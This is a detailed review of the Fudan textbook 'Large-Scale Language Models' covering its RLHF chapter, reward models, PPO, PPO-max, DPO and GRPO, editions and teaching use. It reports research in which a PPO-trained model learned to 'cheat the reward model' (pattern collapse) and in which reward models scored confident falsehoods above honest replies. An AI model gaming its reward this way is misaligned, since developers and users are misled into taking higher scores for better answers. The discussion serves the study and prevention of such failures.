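# The Fudan textbook "Large-Scale Language Models: From Theory to Practice" (2023)

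## How the book was written and what it covers

*Large-Scale Language Models: From Theory to Practice* is a Chinese textbook on how to build the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Zhang Qi, Gui Tao, Zheng Rui and Huang Xuanjing of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote it for people who were trying to catch up after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ten months after that release, they put a free PDF, *大规模语言模型* (2023), on the book's website. Its title page is dated 10 September 2023 and marked "preview edition". A first printed edition followed, and then a second edition, *Large Language Models* by Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025).

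Zhang Qi explains the book's timing in the preview's preface. Google's BERT model of 2018 had made it normal to train a network on a lot of text and then adapt it to a task, but each adapted model still did only one task. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 wrote impressive text but did not beat systems trained for a single task, and Zhang says its influence stayed mostly among specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. ChatGPT then did many tasks with one model, and did many of them better than the specialised systems.

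OpenAI did not publish the details of how it built ChatGPT, so outsiders largely had to figure out for themselves how several kinds of training worked and depended on each other. The models were also so large that training them required distributed computing, which splits one job across many machines. Zhang regards this as a further hurdle for researchers whose background was in language algorithms. The book took eight months to write and draws on the authors' own work with large models and their experience teaching distributed systems and parallel computing.

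The field changed quickly during the eight months it took to write the book. Zhang counts more than a hundred large language models released in China and abroad by June 2023, and admits that even people with nearly thirty years in the field had trouble keeping up. He reports that papers on language models made up under 5% of submissions to EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, in 2022 and over 20% in 2023. He writes that choosing which work to include was the hardest part of the job. Zhang and his co-authors restructured and rewrote the chapters several times, and he still expects that quite a few errors remain.

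The preface describes the preview as an introductory guide and as a supplementary text for the large language model part of a senior undergraduate or postgraduate NLP course. Zhang advises readers to take courses in deep learning and NLP first, and expects them to know the basics of distributed computing and heterogeneous computing (mixing different kinds of processor). For readers who want to go deeper into training or running models, Zhang also recommends studying distributed systems, parallel computing and CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's graphics chips.

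Zhang also writes that, because the research was moving fast and many questions were open, the authors tried to cover every side of it and avoid opinions and conclusions that lacked broad consensus. They departed from this in chapter 1, where they write that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, displayed abilities close to "artificial general intelligence", a claim many researchers disputed at the time.

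### The Fudan group and the MOSS chatbot

The book came out of Fudan NLP Lab, which was founded by Wu Lide, a chief professor at Fudan. The lab describes itself as one of the earliest in China to work on language processing and information retrieval, with more than 40 years of history. Huang received her doctorate from Fudan in 1998 and is a professor there. Zhang received his in 2009 and joined the School of Computer Science that April, according to a short biography on the Association for Computational Linguistics wiki. Huang, Zhang and Gui appear among the teachers on the lab's staff list, but Zheng does not.

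The same list includes Qiu Xipeng, who is linked to MOSS, the chatbot for which the group was best known in 2023. Fudan opened MOSS to the public on 20 February 2023, ahead of Baidu and other Chinese developers, and so many people tried it that the server crashed. Qian (2023), in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing*, attributed the chatbot to Qiu's team in the NLP group, with support from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

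Booksellers have advertised the first printed edition by claiming that the authors' team developed MOSS from scratch. This is true of the laboratory but rather misleading about the four authors. Qiu led the developers, as SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023) confirms, and is the corresponding author of *MOSS*, the technical paper on the chatbot by Sun, Zhang and colleagues. Huang is the only one of the book's authors who is also among the paper's 24 (the Zhang named here is Zhang Xiaotian).

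A second reason not to rely on the advertisement is that the book teaches reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Sun and colleagues deliberately did not use for MOSS. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the developers then adjust the model towards the kind of answer people preferred. Sun and colleagues avoided it because they found it sensitive to its settings and hard to tune in practice. They also could not afford much human annotation, so they had AI models judge which answers were better. They trained a separate model on those judgements and used it to put a quality tag in front of each answer in the training conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the tagged conversations taught MOSS to tell good answers from poor ones, and the high-quality tag was then added to each user's request.

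The authors' practical experience of RLHF came from a different project with a similar name, MOSS-RLHF. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) reported on it that July in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, two months before the preview. All four of the book's authors took part in this project, alongside staff of the technology company ByteDance. Zheng is the report's first author, and Qiu is a co-author. The team released its code and reward models, and the book uses that code for its exercises. Of the 13 students whom Zhang thanks in the preface, seven have names that match co-authors of the MOSS-RLHF report.

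### From language model to assistant in four stages

Zhang and colleagues begin chapter 1 with the definition of a language model: a probability distribution over sequences of words, which gives every sequence a number for how likely it is to occur as a sentence. Nobody could store those numbers one by one. Taking the roughly 70,000 words of a standard Chinese dictionary and sentences of 20 words, the authors arrive at about 8 × 10⁹⁶ of them. The first step towards something workable is to treat a sentence as if someone produced it one word at a time, from left to right:

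P(w₁w₂…wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₘ | w₁…wₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. The book's example is a five-word Chinese sentence meaning "turn effort into a habit", whose probability is a product of five such factors. This rewriting does not make the problem any smaller, since the last factor still depends on all the earlier words. Older "n-gram" models used only the previous few words and counted how often short runs of words occurred, so they had no evidence about runs missing from their text. Neural networks replaced the counts with learned numerical representations, so what a model learns about one word can carry over to similar words.

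The text itself contains the correct next word, so no one has to label anything, and developers can train on as much text as they can collect. The book reserves the name "large" for models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, but its own list of large models goes down to about six billion.

Zhang and colleagues organise the book around the four stages of turning a model that predicts the next word into an assistant. They credit the scheme to a talk by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, at Microsoft's Build conference in 2023. OpenAI had published so little that a conference talk was among the better sources available. The figures below for OpenAI's process come from the book. GPUs are the graphics chips on which developers train neural networks.

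| Stage | Data | Method | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Hundreds of billions of words from books, encyclopedias, web pages and so on | Next-word prediction | Base model | Over 1,000 GPUs for months |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Tens of thousands of user instructions with answers | Next-word prediction | SFT model | 1 to 100 GPUs for days |
| Reward modelling | About a million pairs of answers that people have compared | Two-way classification | Reward model | 1 to 100 GPUs for days |
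| Reinforcement learning | About 100,000 user instructions | Reinforcement learning | RL model | 1 to 100 GPUs for days |

Pre-training takes nearly all the computation. The book estimates that GPT-3 would have needed 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for close to a month, at half their theoretical speed. (It gives the total as 3,640 "PFlops", which only works as an amount of computation if it means 3,640 days at 10¹⁵ operations per second.) The actual training needed more chips or more time, since OpenAI used an older chip. Two later models of about the same size give a more realistic idea. OPT took 992 A100s nearly two months, and BLOOM took 384 of them three and a half months. Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text that someone has started. Some researchers believe that the model also picks up factual knowledge and common sense in the process, a view the book reports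 without endorsing.

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the training algorithm but changes the data to prompts paired with ideal answers. In the preview's example, the prompt is a question about how many campuses Fudan University has. The ideal answer lists four, Handan, Xinjiangwan, Fenglin and Zhangjiang, identifies Handan as the main one, and gives the Shanghai district of each. From many such pairs, a model learns to answer a question, where a base model might only continue the text. It also gains some ability to handle tasks that were not in the data. The book puts MOSS in this class, together with Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGLM-6B, three other open models of early 2023. Because the datasets are small, the book treats the choice of examples as the main research problem at this stage.

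The reward model, by contrast, is of no use to the public. It ranks several answers that the SFT model has given to the same prompt by quality. Training it requires people to compare a very large number of answers, which Zhang and colleagues stress is laborious. In the samples they reproduce from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, all the answers read fluently, so annotators need detailed ranking rules, must follow them carefully, and have to agree with one another. Zhang and colleagues then raise a more basic difficulty, which is that judging any answer to any prompt would be about as hard as writing the answers. Developers therefore have to decide which kinds of prompt they will trust the reward model on, and Zhang and colleagues consider how to set that limit an unsolved problem.

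The last stage trains the SFT model without human-written ideal answers. The model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in this book) adjusts the SFT model's parameters so that later responses score higher. The book cites InstructGPT's results as evidence that this gives much better answers than fine-tuning alone in a model of the same size. It does not try to explain why, noting that no complete and generally accepted explanation existed as of September 2023, and here it does follow the policy in its preface. It also cites Karpathy's warning that reinforcement learning lowers the base model's entropy, which makes its answers less varied. The book describes applying the method well to a large model as "very difficult", because the method is unstable, has many settings to get right, and inherits the reward model's mistakes.

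### The eight chapters

After the introduction, the chapters of the preview follow the same order in three parts: pre-training, instruction following, and application with evaluation.

| Part | Chapter | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1. Introduction | 1–12 |
| Pre-training | 2. Foundations of large language models | 13–44 |
| | 3. Training data | 45–73 |
| | 4. Distributed training | 74–117 |
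| Instruction following | 5. Supervised fine-tuning | 118–144 |
| | 6. Reinforcement learning | 145–176 |
| Application and evaluation | 7. Applications | 177–223 |
| | 8. Evaluation | from 224 |

Reward modelling is part of chapter 6, which is 32 pages long, about an eighth of the book. Evaluation gets slightly more space, since its last section starts on page 257, and about five of its pages (228 to 232) cover ethics and safety. Distributed training gets 44 pages, which fits Zhang's remarks about what language researchers were missing. The chapter on applications is even longer and covers prompting a model to reason in steps, software for connecting it to outside tools and documents, agents that plan their own tasks, models that also take images, and methods for running a model faster.

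"Practice" in the title mostly means code. Chapter 2 builds the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, piece by piece in the PyTorch library, then describes the structure of Meta's LLaMA. For older kinds of language model, it refers readers to a companion volume, *Introduction to Natural Language Processing* by Zhang, Gui and Huang (2023). Chapter 4 ends with a LLaMA training run on DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for distributed training, and chapter 5 with a fine-tuning exercise on the related DeepSpeed-Chat. The last 11 pages of chapter 6, a third of its length, go through the MOSS-RLHF code, which trains a reward model and then tunes a language model against it.

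## How the 2023 text teaches human feedback training and alignment

Zhang and colleagues argue for alignment in one paragraph of Chapter 6 of the preview. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model can follow instructions and hold a conversation, but they warn that its size and that of its training data make it hard to understand or predict. It may do serious harm once deployed, and they think the risk grows as models become more powerful, are used for more purposes and interact with people more often. Researchers therefore try to align models with human values, which Zhang and colleagues summarize as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, following OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

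The paragraph gives no examples of serious harm and quickly moves on to a method. The book argues that because helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness reflect human preferences, it is natural to train a model on those preferences. This argument is least convincing for honesty, because people can usually tell which of two answers they find more helpful but can't reliably pick the true one unless they already know the facts. Honesty also gets little attention in the rest of the chapter, which describes one dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

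### Three arguments for reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues give three reasons for using reinforcement learning as well as SFT. They draw on a talk that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave at Berkeley in April 2023, and on "related discussions" that they don't identify. UC Berkeley described Schulman as the leader of a team working on ChatGPT and RLHF, and listed PPO among his earlier work.

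One argument for using a reward model is that it scores the whole answer, so it can accept many phrasings and still detect a small change that reverses the meaning. SFT compares the model's output with a reference answer token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). This penalises a good answer that uses different words, and it barely registers some small changes that matter a lot. The authors give the example of negation, where a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a text while hardly changing a loss summed over all its tokens.

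*Large-Scale Language Models: From Theory to Practice* also argues that reinforcement learning suits long conversations, where success depends on all the turns together, because a reward can account for the background and coherence of the whole conversation. However, the training the book then teaches scores one reply at a time, given the conversation so far, so it doesn't really deliver this benefit.

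The remaining argument concerns hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods. The Decoder reported Schulman's reasoning from what seems to be the same talk under another title. Suppose a fine-tuning example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the correct answer, "Solo". If that fact wasn't in the model's pre-training data, the example trains the model to answer even when it lacks the information. Zhang and colleagues propose a reward that discourages this, with a very high score for a correct answer, a low to middling score for declining to answer, and a heavily negative score for a wrong answer. Hallucination seems to have been the talk's main subject, judging by the opening headings in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Class Central's outline of the recording.

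Chapter 6 presents all this with few caveats and calls reinforcement learning an indispensable step in building a large language model. That claim is too strong, because the authors' own laboratory had released MOSS without it. Chapter 1 is more careful, noting that there was no agreed explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage over SFT.

A month after the preview, Sun (2023) proposed compounding error as a different explanation in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*. During SFT, a model only continues text that someone else wrote well. When it makes a mistake in its own answer, it continues from text unlike its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own output.

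### How the reward model learns

The chapter's main example of preference data is HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply.

For the helpfulness data, the workers asked the model for help with tasks such as editing a document or talking through a decision, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to make the model misbehave, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, and chose the *more harmful* reply. Training a reward model to prefer harmless answers requires reversing those choices, a step the chapter leaves out. Because each choice shaped the rest of the conversation, the helpfulness conversations tended to become more helpful and the harmlessness ones more harmful.

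The workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply. Anthropic dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference and discarded the strength ratings for the rest, so a mild preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. The training set has about 161,000 comparisons. In research by the textbook's own team using this data, Zheng and colleagues counted 118,000 helpful examples and 42,000 harmless ones.

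Zhang and colleagues explain that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. A model can avoid harm by saying it doesn't know, but that doesn't help the person asking. A model that puts too much emphasis on helping may produce something harmful. Harm also depends on the setting, since toxic text would be harmful from a chatbot but could help train a filter for toxic text. Their solution is to train one reward model on both kinds of data, so that the assistant helps with ordinary requests and politely refuses harmful ones. They don't discuss how much of each kind to use.

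To build the reward model, a developer takes a pre-trained language model, removes the layer that turns its internal state into word probabilities, and adds a layer that outputs a single number. (The preview calls the removed part the "non-embedding layer", probably a mistranslation of "unembedding layer", the term Zheng and colleagues use.) Training then pushes the score of the preferred answer, r_w, above the score of the rejected one, r_l:

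probability that the preferred answer wins = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Suppose the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, which gives a probability of 0.731 and a loss of 0.313. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.269 and the loss 1.313, so training would adjust the model more strongly. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as the original pair.

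Equation 6.5 in the preview is missing a minus sign, so a program that minimised it would learn to score preferred answers below rejected ones. The book's notation page defines a loss as a negative log-likelihood, which confirms the error.

Equation 6.6 restores the minus sign and adds a second term, meant to also train the reward model to write the preferred answer. This term appears to have the wrong sign too, since minimising it would make the preferred answer less likely. Both errors also appear in the July 2023 report by Zheng and colleagues. The chapter's code has the minus sign in the first term and uses an ordinary language-model loss for the second, so students are better off running the code than copying the equations.

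Table 6.1 also fails to show the difference between a "chosen" and a "rejected" conversation from HH-RLHF, because both columns contain the same text, a list of English swear words with a follow-up question.

### Testing the hallucination argument

The preview doesn't put numbers on its reward for honesty, but suppose a right answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −4. A model that is right with probability p then scores p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 points on average when it answers, so it does better to decline when its chance of being right is below 80%. If declining scored half a point, which is closer to the preview's "low to middling" score, the threshold would rise to 90%.

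In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reached the same rule by starting with the confidence threshold. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, they set the penalty for a mistake at t/(1 − t), which is 4 when t is 80%. They want to change the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing is always the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined worked this way. They want test instructions to state the penalty and the threshold.

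So Zhang and colleagues are right that a suitable reward can discourage guessing. But the benefit comes from the reward, and reinforcement learning on right-or-wrong marks would encourage guessing just as those tests do. The chapter never shows how to build the reward it recommends. Its reward model learns from comparisons, which record which of two answers won but not whether either was correct, so when both are false, the more persuasive one still ranks higher.

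Schulman made much the same point, according to The Decoder. A reward model trained on rankings doesn't indicate how much better or more correct an answer is, and annotators often lack the information to check a claim, so they approve "what's convincing, what sounds right". Zhang and colleagues report Schulman's hopes for reinforcement learning but not these reservations.

Zheng and colleagues also had their own evidence, from the test examples where their reward models' scores conflicted most with human judgments. In the English data, the reward model gave low scores to replies that admitted to lacking information and high scores to replies that seemed helpful but contained falsehoods. When someone asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, it scored an inaccurate description higher than a reply asking for more details. In Chinese, it scored a longer, invented biography of the gymnast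 Zou Kai higher than a correct one. These were the worst cases and may not be typical, but they show the mistake that the reward in chapter 6 is meant to prevent.

Later research on RLHF is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) reports that models trained with RLHF still often try to answer questions beyond their knowledge.

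### The KL penalty and PPO

With a reward model in hand, a developer could simply train the language model to score as high as possible. The chapter adds a restraint, the KL penalty:

total reward = r(x, y) − η × KL(trained model, SFT model)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The code applies the penalty to each token. If the SFT model gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the trained model gives it 0.5, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.693. With η at 0.05, the penalty for that token is about 0.035 points. An answer with 200 such tokens would lose about 7 points, so its reward score would have to be about 7 points higher to offset the penalty.

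Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model producing different kinds of answers instead of converging on one kind too early. It also keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

PPO then does the training, with four models in memory at once:

- The policy model is the language model in training, and writes the answers.
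- The reward model scores them.
- The critic predicts, partway through an answer, how much reward is still to come.
- The reference model is a frozen copy of the SFT model, which the KL penalty needs for comparison.

In the MOSS-RLHF code at the end of the chapter, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model, and only the policy model and the critic change during training. Running four models takes a lot of computing power. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still counts PPO as an important baseline, but lists the computing power it needs among its limitations. Later methods such as DPO and GRPO do without some of these models.

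The authors build up to PPO from a simpler method, the policy gradient. The model writes some answers, and training makes every token choice in an answer more likely in proportion to the answer's score, R:

gradient of expected reward = average of R × Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ)

For a language model, sₜ is the prompt plus the text so far, and aₜ is the next token. If all scores are positive, training pushes up the probability of every sampled choice. A good choice that wasn't sampled then loses probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Subtracting the average score deals with this. Every token also gets equal credit, even if it didn't improve the answer, so the textbook counts only the rewards that follow a choice and discounts distant ones. These changes lead to the *advantage*, which measures how much better a choice turned out than the critic predicted.

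The chapter teaches generalised advantage estimation, which uses a setting λ between 0 and 1 to blend two ways of estimating the advantage. Adding up all the actual later rewards gives the right answer on average but varies widely from sample to sample. Relying on the critic's next prediction is steadier but only as accurate as the critic. Suppose two tokens remain, the critic predicts a reward of 0.5 before the first and 0.9 after it, and the final score is 0.8. The prediction rises by 0.4 after the first token, and the final score is 0.1 below the second prediction. With λ at 0.9 and no discounting, the first token's advantage is 0.4 + 0.9 × (−0.1) = 0.31.

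A plain policy gradient has to discard its samples after each update, since an older version of the model wrote them. PPO reuses them by weighting each choice by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. This correction becomes unreliable when the two versions differ a lot, so the main variant of PPO clips the ratio:

objective = the smaller of ratio × A and clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

If ε = 0.2 and a choice with an advantage A of +2 has become 1.5 times as likely as before, the objective without clipping would be 1.5 × 2 = 3.0. Clipping caps the ratio at 1.2 and lowers the objective to 2.4, so making the choice even more likely no longer raises it. With an advantage of −2, the unclipped value is −3.0 and the clipped value is −2.4. The objective uses the smaller value, −3.0, so the full penalty still pushes the model to make the choice less likely.

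This part of the preview has two more problems. Equation 6.35 gives the probability of a state given an action, while the equations around it correctly give the probability of an action given a state. The book also calls PPO the "off-policy" version of the policy gradient, meaning that one model learns from another's behaviour. PPO does reuse slightly old samples, but Sun describes its data as "(almost) on-policy" and attributes much of PPO's stability to that.

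### PPO-max and the research behind the chapter

Zhang and colleagues mention that their laboratory developed a more stable version of PPO, called PPO-max, but they don't explain what it changes. Its parts appear only as switches in the code. Zheng and colleagues explain the changes in their report. They ran most of their experiments on a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned on a million instructions and then trained with PPO, using 20,000 prompts for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness.

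Standard PPO went wrong in a way that was hard to spot. The training loss settled down nicely and the rewards rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The model had learned to "cheat the reward model", as Zheng and colleagues put it, with specific patterns that earned unusually high scores. They call this pattern collapse. Its signs were longer answers, a growing distance from the SFT model, and lower perplexity, which means that the model had become more certain of its own wording. They tried many remedies:

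| Change | Finding | In PPO-max? |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise and clip the rewards | Steadier, but collapse may still come later | Yes |
| KL penalty on each token | Critical to stability; allows longer training | Yes |
| Bonus for varied output | Failed after a 10% change in one setting | No |
| Train the critic before PPO starts | Steadier training | Yes |
| Skip SFT and start from the base model | Severe loss of language ability | No |
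| Mix in pre-training text | Reduces the loss of language understanding | Yes |

PPO-max also clips the critic's loss, limits the size of each update, and keeps only a small store of past answers. With these changes, training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues give PPO's clipped objective more than a page, with two figures, and the KL penalty about half a page. But in the experiments, changing the clipping value made little difference and didn't stabilise training as the KL penalty did. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) takes the more usual view that PPO's stability comes from the clipped objective, although it also describes PPO-max as more stable.

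The finished models clearly outperformed their SFT versions, especially on harmlessness. On English harmlessness prompts, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the SFT model 5%, and judged the rest ties. The gap on helpfulness was much smaller, 44% to 30%. Zheng and colleagues also compared their models with ChatGPT on harmlessness, using GPT-4 as the judge. PPO-max reduced the share of losses to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. The researchers describe this in the report's introduction as "comparable alignment performance with ChatGPT", which is generous, since they acknowledge in the results section that their models still lag behind.

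The Chinese model did worse after PPO on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, and mixing in pre-training text recovered only part of the drop. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had little Chinese preference data, hadn't studied how model size affects the results, and had focused more on stability than on final performance.

### Exploiting the reward model

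Chapter 6 does not discuss reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward model. It comes closest when it explains that the KL penalty keeps answers near those the reward model saw in training, and when it remarks that the reference model prevents extreme changes. Chapter 1 adds that a reward model can't be expected to judge every kind of prompt well. None of these passages warns that training pushes the model toward answers the reward model overrates, or that answers may be getting worse as the score rises.

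The omission is odd because all four authors had co-published the finding about cheating two months earlier. It also matters in practice because the MOSS-RLHF code records two of the measurements that Zheng and colleagues recommend for catching a collapse, the model's perplexity and its distance from the SFT model, but Zhang and colleagues don't tell the student what to look for in either one.

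## The printed editions and use in university teaching

The Publishing House of Electronics Industry released the first printed edition in 2024, according to the reading list for *Principles and Applications of Large Language Models*, a course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The paperback is part of a series on general intelligence and large models, and the publisher supplied slides for the whole book.

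The first printed edition closely follows the preview. It has the same eight chapters in the same order, and nearly all the section headings match. The first seven chapters grew from 223 pages to 244, though a different page layout may account for some of that. The main change in the contents list is that chapters 2 to 8 each end with a section called "practical reflections" (实践思考), which chapters 2 to 7 of the preview lacked. The new sections are only a page or two long.

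Chapter 6, on reinforcement learning, is about three pages longer in the first printed edition than in the free preview PDF, with two more pages for the practical reflections and one more on reward models. The PPO section is still 12 pages and the MOSS-RLHF code walkthrough is still 11, so students who had read the PDF had already seen most of what the printed edition teaches about human feedback. The PDF's sign errors in the reward-model equations may remain in print, so it is worth checking those equations against the code.

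### The second edition

Zhang and colleagues organized the 2025 second edition around the same four stages, although their English description now calls the second stage "instruction fine-tuning". They also promise practical experience in making models more capable and efficient and in applying them in real settings, and they highlight multimodal learning (models that handle images as well as text) and AI agents. The book had already covered all these topics before the second edition.

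| Topic | Preview | First printed edition | Authors' description of the second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12 pages | 12 pages | Reinforcement learning named, no algorithm given |
| Evaluation | At least 34 pages | 39 pages | Not mentioned |
| Ethics and safety (within evaluation) | 5 pages | 5 pages | Not mentioned |
| Agents | 8 pages | 9 pages | Named as a popular topic |
| Multimodal models | 9 pages | 10 pages | Named as a popular topic |
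| Efficiency | 7 pages on running models | 6 pages on running models | Named |

A description of a few lines can leave out a whole chapter, so it's weak evidence that the authors cut or neglected evaluation and safety. The description does show which topics they thought would attract readers in 2025. *Sitemap*, the index of Huang's website, instead describes the second edition as an introduction to language modelling, distributed training and reinforcement learning, with exercises in DeepSpeed-Chat. That summary would fit the 2023 text just as well and may be left over from it.

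The same index lists research that the authors could have drawn on for a revision. In January 2024 all four took part in a sequel to the MOSS-RLHF report, on reward models. They used a vote among several reward models to estimate how strong the preference was in each human comparison. The preference data in chapter 6 includes no measure of preference strength.

Their group also moved into agents, building AgentGym, a set of environments for training and testing them, and then AgentGym-RL, which applies reinforcement learning across many turns of interaction. This is closer to the training for long conversations that they argued for in the preview but didn't teach.

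The second edition may also be free. Huang's page for it has a link labelled "Download book here", so the authors seem to offer at least part of it online, as they did in 2023.

### Why a chapter built on PPO came to look dated

Researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO) in May 2023, about four months before the preview, but neither the preview nor the first printed edition has a section on it. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in February 2024 and made it well known with its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. Readers would expect a 2025 textbook to cover both methods, but the authors' short descriptions of the second edition mention neither.

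DPO starts from the goal that chapter 6 sets for PPO, which is a high reward minus a KL penalty of strength η. There is a formula for the model that would achieve this goal perfectly. It takes the SFT model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(reward / η), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = η × log(P(y | x) / P_SFT(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

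Here P is the probability from the model in training. The reward model's loss uses only the *difference* between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model directly:

loss = −log σ(η × [log(P(y_w) / P_SFT(y_w)) − log(P(y_l) / P_SFT(y_l))])

Suppose η is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer four times as likely as it was under the SFT model and the rejected answer half as likely. The two logarithms are 1.386 and −0.693, so the bracket comes to 2.079 and the loss to 0.595. Before training, both ratios were 1 and the loss was 0.693.

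This method needs two models in memory instead of PPO's four, and the model doesn't have to generate answers during training. However, it learns from a fixed collection of answers, which other models may have generated, so it loses the advantage Sun saw in reinforcement learning, that the model trains on its own output.

GRPO keeps the reinforcement learning but drops the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For mathematics and other tasks where a program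 can check the answer, developers don't need a reward model either.

A student who wants to tune a model on preferences can now skip most of the 12 pages on PPO, and one who uses GRPO doesn't need generalised advantage estimation. The rest of chapter 6 is less dated, because DPO is derived directly from the comparison loss and the KL penalty, and GRPO uses PPO's clipping. GRPO also doesn't stop hallucination by itself, since right-or-wrong scores still reward guessing.

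Fudan University's *CS40008.01 NLP & LLMs* (2026) still taught PPO, covering it with supervised fine-tuning and reward models in week 10 of the spring term. The course also scheduled PPO and DPO for week 14, alongside safety barriers and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses.

### Evidence of teaching use

There is little public evidence that universities teach from the book. The strongest evidence is the short elective on large language models mentioned above, which Shanghai Jiao Tong University's School of Foreign Languages offers as part of a "micro-major", a small supplementary programme. The course lasts eight class hours and earns half a credit. Hu Hai, who runs it, teaches mainly from lecture notes and lists the first printed edition as a reference textbook, so the book is recommended reading at most. The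 syllabus is undated, but its reading list includes books from 2024.

The course is also an odd match for the book, since Hu sets no prerequisites, not even the background courses that Zhang recommends. Students spend two hours on each of four topics: the Transformer and the models built on it; well-known models and the safety, ethical and legal problems they raise; prompts and programming interfaces; and uses such as language learning. Hu's syllabus has no session on reinforcement learning or distributed training, which take up more than a quarter of the first printed edition, and a student could do well on the two assignments without reading those chapters.

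The weekly schedule for Fudan's 2026 course doesn't mention the book. The course follows much the same sequence of topics, from pre-training through human feedback to agents and multimodal models, but any up-to-date course on language models would cover similar material, so the overlap doesn't show that Fudan adopted the book for the course.

The authors have taught natural language processing at Fudan to undergraduates, master's students and doctoral students since 2003, and they may well use the book in their own teaching. However, they mention this experience in connection with their companion volume, *Introduction to Natural Language Processing*, which they describe as a summary of those years of teaching and research.

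There is little sign of official recognition for the book. The several teaching awards Huang lists date from 2021 and 2022, before the book existed. The award most closely related to its contents is a best paper award at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop for research on making PPO stable, the subject of the MOSS-RLHF report. The sales copy for the first printed edition doesn't mention a large print run or a place on an official textbook list, though either would have been a strong selling point.

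The sales copy includes praise from four people in the technology industry: Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan; Hu Guoping of iFlytek; Fan Jianping of Lenovo; and Wang Bin of Xiaomi. None of them describes teaching from the book. Hu makes the most useful point for a teacher, that many students have had no chance to do practical work on large models, but also recommends the book to investors and managers.

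### The Renmin and Zhejiang textbooks

Students who want a free Chinese textbook have at least two other choices. Zhao Xin, Li Junyi and colleagues at Renmin University wrote *大语言模型* ("Large Language Models") for readers who already know deep learning, which is much the same audience as the Fudan book has. It has 4,428 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *LLMBook-zh.github.io*. Users star projects they like or want to find again.

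Springer published the Renmin book in English in February 2026 as *Large Language Models*, by Zhao, Zhou and Li. According to the bookseller Abbey's, AI drafted the translation and people then revised all of it. The English edition has 466 pages. After six chapters on background and pre-training, one of its main parts covers post-training, which includes instruction tuning and alignment. In the Fudan book's first printed edition, reinforcement learning and the section on ethics and safety together fill about 40 of 283 pages, or 14%.

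Zhejiang University's *Foundations of LLMs* is a free PDF whose first edition has six main chapters, starting with traditional language models. According to the online study guide *Stage 4*, the team promises monthly updates and keeps a list of recent papers for each chapter. This is an advantage in a field where GRPO went from a new idea to a standard method between two editions of the Fudan book. The Zhejiang project has more than 11,400 stars, far more than Renmin's, but stars don't show whether anyone has taught from either book.
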